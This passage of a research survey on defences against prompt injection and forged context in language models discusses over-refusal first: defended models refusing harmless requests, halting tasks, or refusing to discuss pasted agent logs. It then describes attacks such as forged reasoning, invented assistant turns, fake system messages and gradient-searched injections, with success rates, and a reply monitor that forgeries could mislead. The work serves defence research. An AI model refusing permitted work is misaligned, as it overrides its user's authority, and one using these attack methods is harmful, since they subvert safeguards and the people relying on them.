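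A filter can't delete the words used in instructions either, because ordinary user messages contain many of the same words. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user turns from a chat dataset. Depending on the tokenizer, 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user turns. A filter could still search for distinctive phrases, since this overlap is in single tokens, but an attacker could reword them.

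Filtering therefore covers one kind of typed imitation, the fake role tag, and leaves forged reasoning and plain JSON untouched.

### Protecting the model's own turn

The interface can also protect a model by rejecting prefills. Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to a model without prefill support ends in a partial assistant reply. Agno, which makes agent software, says in its changelog entry *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that Claude 4.6 and later models all lack this support. Its software avoids the error by adding a user message after the assistant's text.

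Even when the API rejects a prefill, it still accepts the same text as an earlier assistant turn. Rejecting prefills therefore doesn't stop the Context Compliance Attack, which needs only an invented earlier reply. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed this kind of altered text least often in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Since their launch in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have rejected requests that force the model to call a tool, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. This blocks another way to start the model's reply for it, one that lowered refusals in some 2024 models.

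Anthropic also protects the reasoning that passes between Claude and a developer's software. The API returns this reasoning in encrypted blocks, and the software sends them back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before a block have changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the block and continue. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

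Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Someone could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to make Claude decrypt its reasoning and print it. Blocking this may also hinder forgers, who benefit from samples of the real style, but probably only a little, because Ye and colleagues found that one set of samples worked for most of their targets. The check also has nothing to compare in an invented history with no reasoning blocks.

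Google's protection is looser. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted records of a model's reasoning that accompany its replies. Gemini 3 models require a signature on the first function call in each step of the current turn, but the API doesn't check earlier turns or require signatures on ordinary text. The documentation also gives developers two dummy values that skip the check, for cases such as moving a conversation from another model. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives better function calling, not security, as the reason for the stricter checks. In the documented examples, the signature accompanies the model's function call, and the developer's software writes the tool result without one.

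These checks all depend on something software can identify, such as a reserved token, an unfinished assistant turn or an encrypted block. Forged reasoning typed into a user message contains none of these. The software correctly labels it as user text and passes it on, but the model may still treat it as its own reasoning.

### Training models to ignore misplaced instructions

StruQ's training is meant to teach the model to follow only the instructions in the developer's part of the input. About half of the training examples are ordinary. In the rest, the data part of the input contains an extra instruction taken from another example, sometimes after a fake answer and fake markers. The correct output always answers the developer's instruction and ignores any extra one.

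After this training, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and the models' ordinary answers were about as good as before. Automated attacks succeeded more often. One, which used a second language model to rewrite the injection repeatedly, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Another, which used the model's gradients to search for effective strings, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

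*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model to prefer an answer to the legitimate task over an answer to the injected instruction, instead of training it on a single correct output. About 90% of its simulated attacks only add an instruction to the data, and the other 10% also include a fake completed answer.

Neither method protects against fake agent context typed into a chat, because both rely on software to mark which text is instruction and which is data. Chen and colleagues say that StruQ doesn't apply to web chatbots, whose users are unlikely to label the parts of their own messages, and that it isn't designed to stop jailbreaks. If an attacker types everything into the instruction part, the training doesn't teach the model to ignore any of it.

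Newer training at OpenAI does cover conflicts in ordinary chats. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the instruction hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable replies, starting with the highest-ranking role:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$C_i$ is the set of replies that role $i$'s instructions permit, and $B_i$ is the set still acceptable after considering that role. Suppose a system message bans the word "heron" and a user types an imitation tool result ordering the model to say it. The typed result counts as part of the user's message, whatever it looks like. No reply can satisfy both the ban and the order, so the ban stands.

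Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule by writing simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model then generated attacks for each task and revised them based on whether they worked. It kept testing them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved.

They then paid 127 people to attack the model before and after training, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% afterwards, even though their average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. In a separate test on difficult safety-related conversations, with a safety policy in the system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe replies 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

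This is the most relevant training result for a chat-only model because it concerns user messages and refusals. But the human attackers worked on the same kinds of task the model was trained on, and Guo and colleagues report no separate results for forged reasoning or typed tool transcripts.

### Known attacks and new ones

Ye and colleagues argue that current defences work by memorising attacks rather than identifying where a text came from. They point to models that score almost perfectly on injection benchmarks but fail nearly every time against people who adapt their attacks. On this view, models need new training for each new form of attack.

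The StruQ study supports this with a test of BIPIA, a rival defence that also trained a model on examples of injections. On BIPIA's own test set, the defence cut the success rate of orders to ignore earlier instructions from 39% to 5%, but on the StruQ test set it cut the rate only from 67% to 54%. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model may have learned to ignore a type of instruction instead of instructions in a particular part of the input, because BIPIA's injected instructions came from a different source than its legitimate ones. StruQ drew both from the same source to prevent this, but the two defences also differed in other ways.

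The results of Guo and colleagues are some evidence against the memorisation argument. Their trained model also resisted attacks they kept out of training, including a fake system message that gave the attacker authority, and it improved on several test sets with unfamiliar tasks. A model that had only memorised particular attack texts should not have improved this broadly.

It could still have learned a more general pattern, because the attacking model was free to try many strategies during training and may have invented similar impersonations. When Guo and colleagues later trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily. Resistance also doesn't show that a model correctly identifies who wrote a text. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or merely teaches it more patterns. If the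 forged reasoning still had high CoTness after training but the model refused anyway, the defence would be working without correcting the role confusion.

### Marking the role on every token

Role tags mark only the edges of a message, so the model has to work out the role of everything between them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, instead added the role to every token. A model starts by converting each token $x_m$ into a list of numbers called an embedding. They added a second, learned list for the token's role $h_m$:

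$$e_m = E^{\mathrm{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\mathrm{Seg}}[h_m]$$

The four roles were system, user, data and the model's own output. In tests on Llama models, the defence raised average resistance by up to 15.75 points on one set of attacks and up to 18.68 on another, which included harmful requests with jailbreak prompts.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned addition. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The same word therefore has different embeddings in instructions and in data. This lowered average attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, without any training on attacks. The learned addition barely helped under the same conditions, so Wu and colleagues' gains from it may depend on their training set-up.

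Zverev and colleagues assume that the software knows each token's role in advance, and they leave general chatbots out of scope. The assumption fails when a user pastes a web page into a message, because the software can't tell which words are the user's own. But it holds for forged reasoning, because the software knows that the model didn't write anything in the user's message. It could therefore mark every token of the forgery as user text and every token of the model's genuine reasoning as output.

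Role embeddings might therefore help a chat-only model more than their designers intended. However, neither study tested forged reasoning or used models with more than about 13 billion parameters, and a model given the right role might not use that information.

### Training that keeps legitimate guidance

A model trained to distrust tool results may also ignore useful ones. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user authorises a password change and tells the agent to finish without further help. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and completes the task. The defended model stops when it needs the code and asks the user for it.

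RAISED tries to avoid this by using the original model as the teacher. A frozen copy invents small tasks with working tools, many of which require the agent to act on guidance in a tool result. It solves them, then writes injections to place in the results. A second copy, the student, learns to predict the same next tokens as the teacher, whether or not the injection is present:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau} \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')\right), \qquad h_i' \in \{h_i, \tilde h_i\}$$

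Here $\tau$ is a solved task, $q_i$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token at position $i$, and $p_\theta$ is the student's. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The student's input is either the clean text $h_i$ or the injected version $\tilde h_i$, but the teacher always predicts from the clean text. The student therefore learns to behave as if the injection weren't there, while the legitimate content of the tool result stays in place.

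These are the results for the model Gemma-4-12B as a working agent in AgentDojo:

| | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter for injections | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |

On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which tool results can also contain legitimate instructions, SecAlign++ lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 61.7% to 45.6%. RAISED lowered it only to 60.0%, with a similar attack success rate. RAISED also worked on two other models. However, the attacks were not adapted to the defended model, and StruQ's results show how much adaptation can matter.

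RAISED covers injections in tool results, not text typed by the user. Its consistency training could also work in a chat, where the clean version would be the plain request and the altered version would add forged reasoning. If the teacher refused the plain request, the student would learn to refuse both versions. Dhouib and colleagues cite earlier work that used this kind of training against jailbreaks in single-turn prompts. However, a user may want the model to discuss the added text, and a model trained to ignore it would then answer poorly.

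### Judging the request in plain text

JSON tool specifications weaken a model's refusal signal, so Pan and colleagues' SafeKeep first shows the model the request with the specifications rewritten as plain text and asks whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If the model answers no, SafeKeep passes the request to the normal agent with the original JSON. Otherwise, it blocks the tools and starts the model's reply with a short refusal.

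Across four models, this raised refusals of harmful AgentHarm requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and lowered the success of injections in InjecAgent from 25.6% to 2.5%. Pan and colleagues also tested a control that made the same safety judgement but kept the JSON:

| Harmful requests refused (%) | No safeguard | Judgement with JSON | Judgement with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 |
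| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 45.0 | 70.6 |

The plain-text rewriting made a large difference to the two small open models. The two closed models refused about 68% of harmful requests on average both with and without it, so the extra safety judgement accounts for their whole rise in refusals.

The rewriting did help GPT-5.4-mini with harmless requests. AgentHarm contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the share of harmless ones each agent handled correctly can be worked out from its overall accuracy. For GPT-5.4-mini, this was about 57% with the JSON judgement and 87% with plain text. It refused more harmful requests with JSON partly because it was more likely to refuse any request. The same calculation shows that SafeKeep reduced the share of harmless requests handled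 correctly from about 98% to 89% across all four models.

Pan and colleagues tested SafeKeep only on agent benchmarks. An ordinary chat has no tool specifications to rewrite, but a similar safeguard could rewrite the user's whole message in plain prose, judge whether the rewrite seems safe, and if so answer the original. Ye and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect this to work against forged reasoning, because most of the forgeries failed once rewritten in ordinary language. An attacker who knew about the rewriting could try to write text that would still work afterward, such as a false claim or a detailed plan.

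SafeKeep's last step uses a prefill to begin the refusal, so it would also need changing for some models. On Claude 4.6 and later, the developer would instead have to return a fixed refusal or ask the model for one in a new message.

Another defence is to check the reply. This suits a chat-only model because its only output is text, and a harmful answer looks much the same whatever prompted it. Guo and colleagues had a second copy of their trained model read the conversation and the reply, then judge whether the reply broke the hierarchy. Human attackers then succeeded on 7.1% of tasks instead of 11.7%, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 if the tasks are independent). The monitor also read the attacker's message, so a forgery could mislead it too. A monitor given only the reply would avoid this problem but have less context.

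Simple reminders are weaker. In the StruQ experiments, telling Llama-7B not to follow instructions in the data lowered the success rate of fake turns in the exact prompt format from 96% to 83%. Repeating the developer's task after the data instead lowered it to 39%. These results are old and come from a small model. A reminder also needs a trusted instruction to repeat, and when the user is the attacker, only the system prompt and the provider's own rules can supply one.

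### The cost of too much suspicion

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model should be able to read and discuss a pasted transcript without obeying any instructions in it. A defence that makes the model ignore or refuse such text fails this standard, even if it stops every attack.

Guo and colleagues' results show that training a model to resist attacks can make it worse at handling harmless requests. Some of their training tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system prompt described as not confidential. Without these tasks, average resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these tasks, the trained model did slightly worse on ordinary chat, beating OpenAI's older o1 model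 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% before training.

Filters can also damage legitimate text. StruQ's filter deletes every pair of hash marks, which would remove the heading formatting from many documents written in Markdown, a common text format. If a programmer pasted a faulty chat template and asked for help, the filter might delete the markers they were asking about. Converting the markers into ordinary characters avoids this problem because the model can still read them.

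Forged reasoning creates a harder trade-off. Ye and colleagues argue that if a model can't tell forged reasoning from its own, it can defend itself only by distrusting both. It would then spend effort checking its own conclusions, and attackers could keep searching for forgeries that passed the check. The model would also no longer always act on its conclusions, so its written reasoning would be a less reliable guide to its behaviour, making it harder to monitor.

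They see the same problem with user commands. A model that blocks uploads because they resemble known attacks may also refuse an upload that its user wants, replacing the user's authority with its own judgement of what looks suspicious.

Tests for these drawbacks rarely include the case most relevant to fake agent context, in which a user pastes a real agent log into a chat and asks what went wrong. The log may contain tool calls, failed commands, the agent's reasoning and even an injection that caused the failure. The model has to explain all of this, quoting the injection if necessary, without following the injected instructions. A benchmark could pair such logs with forged ones that contain harmful requests, and score a defence on both. If a defence blocked the forgeries but also made the model refuse to discuss the real logs, that would suggest the model was responding to the format of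 the text rather than to who wrote it.
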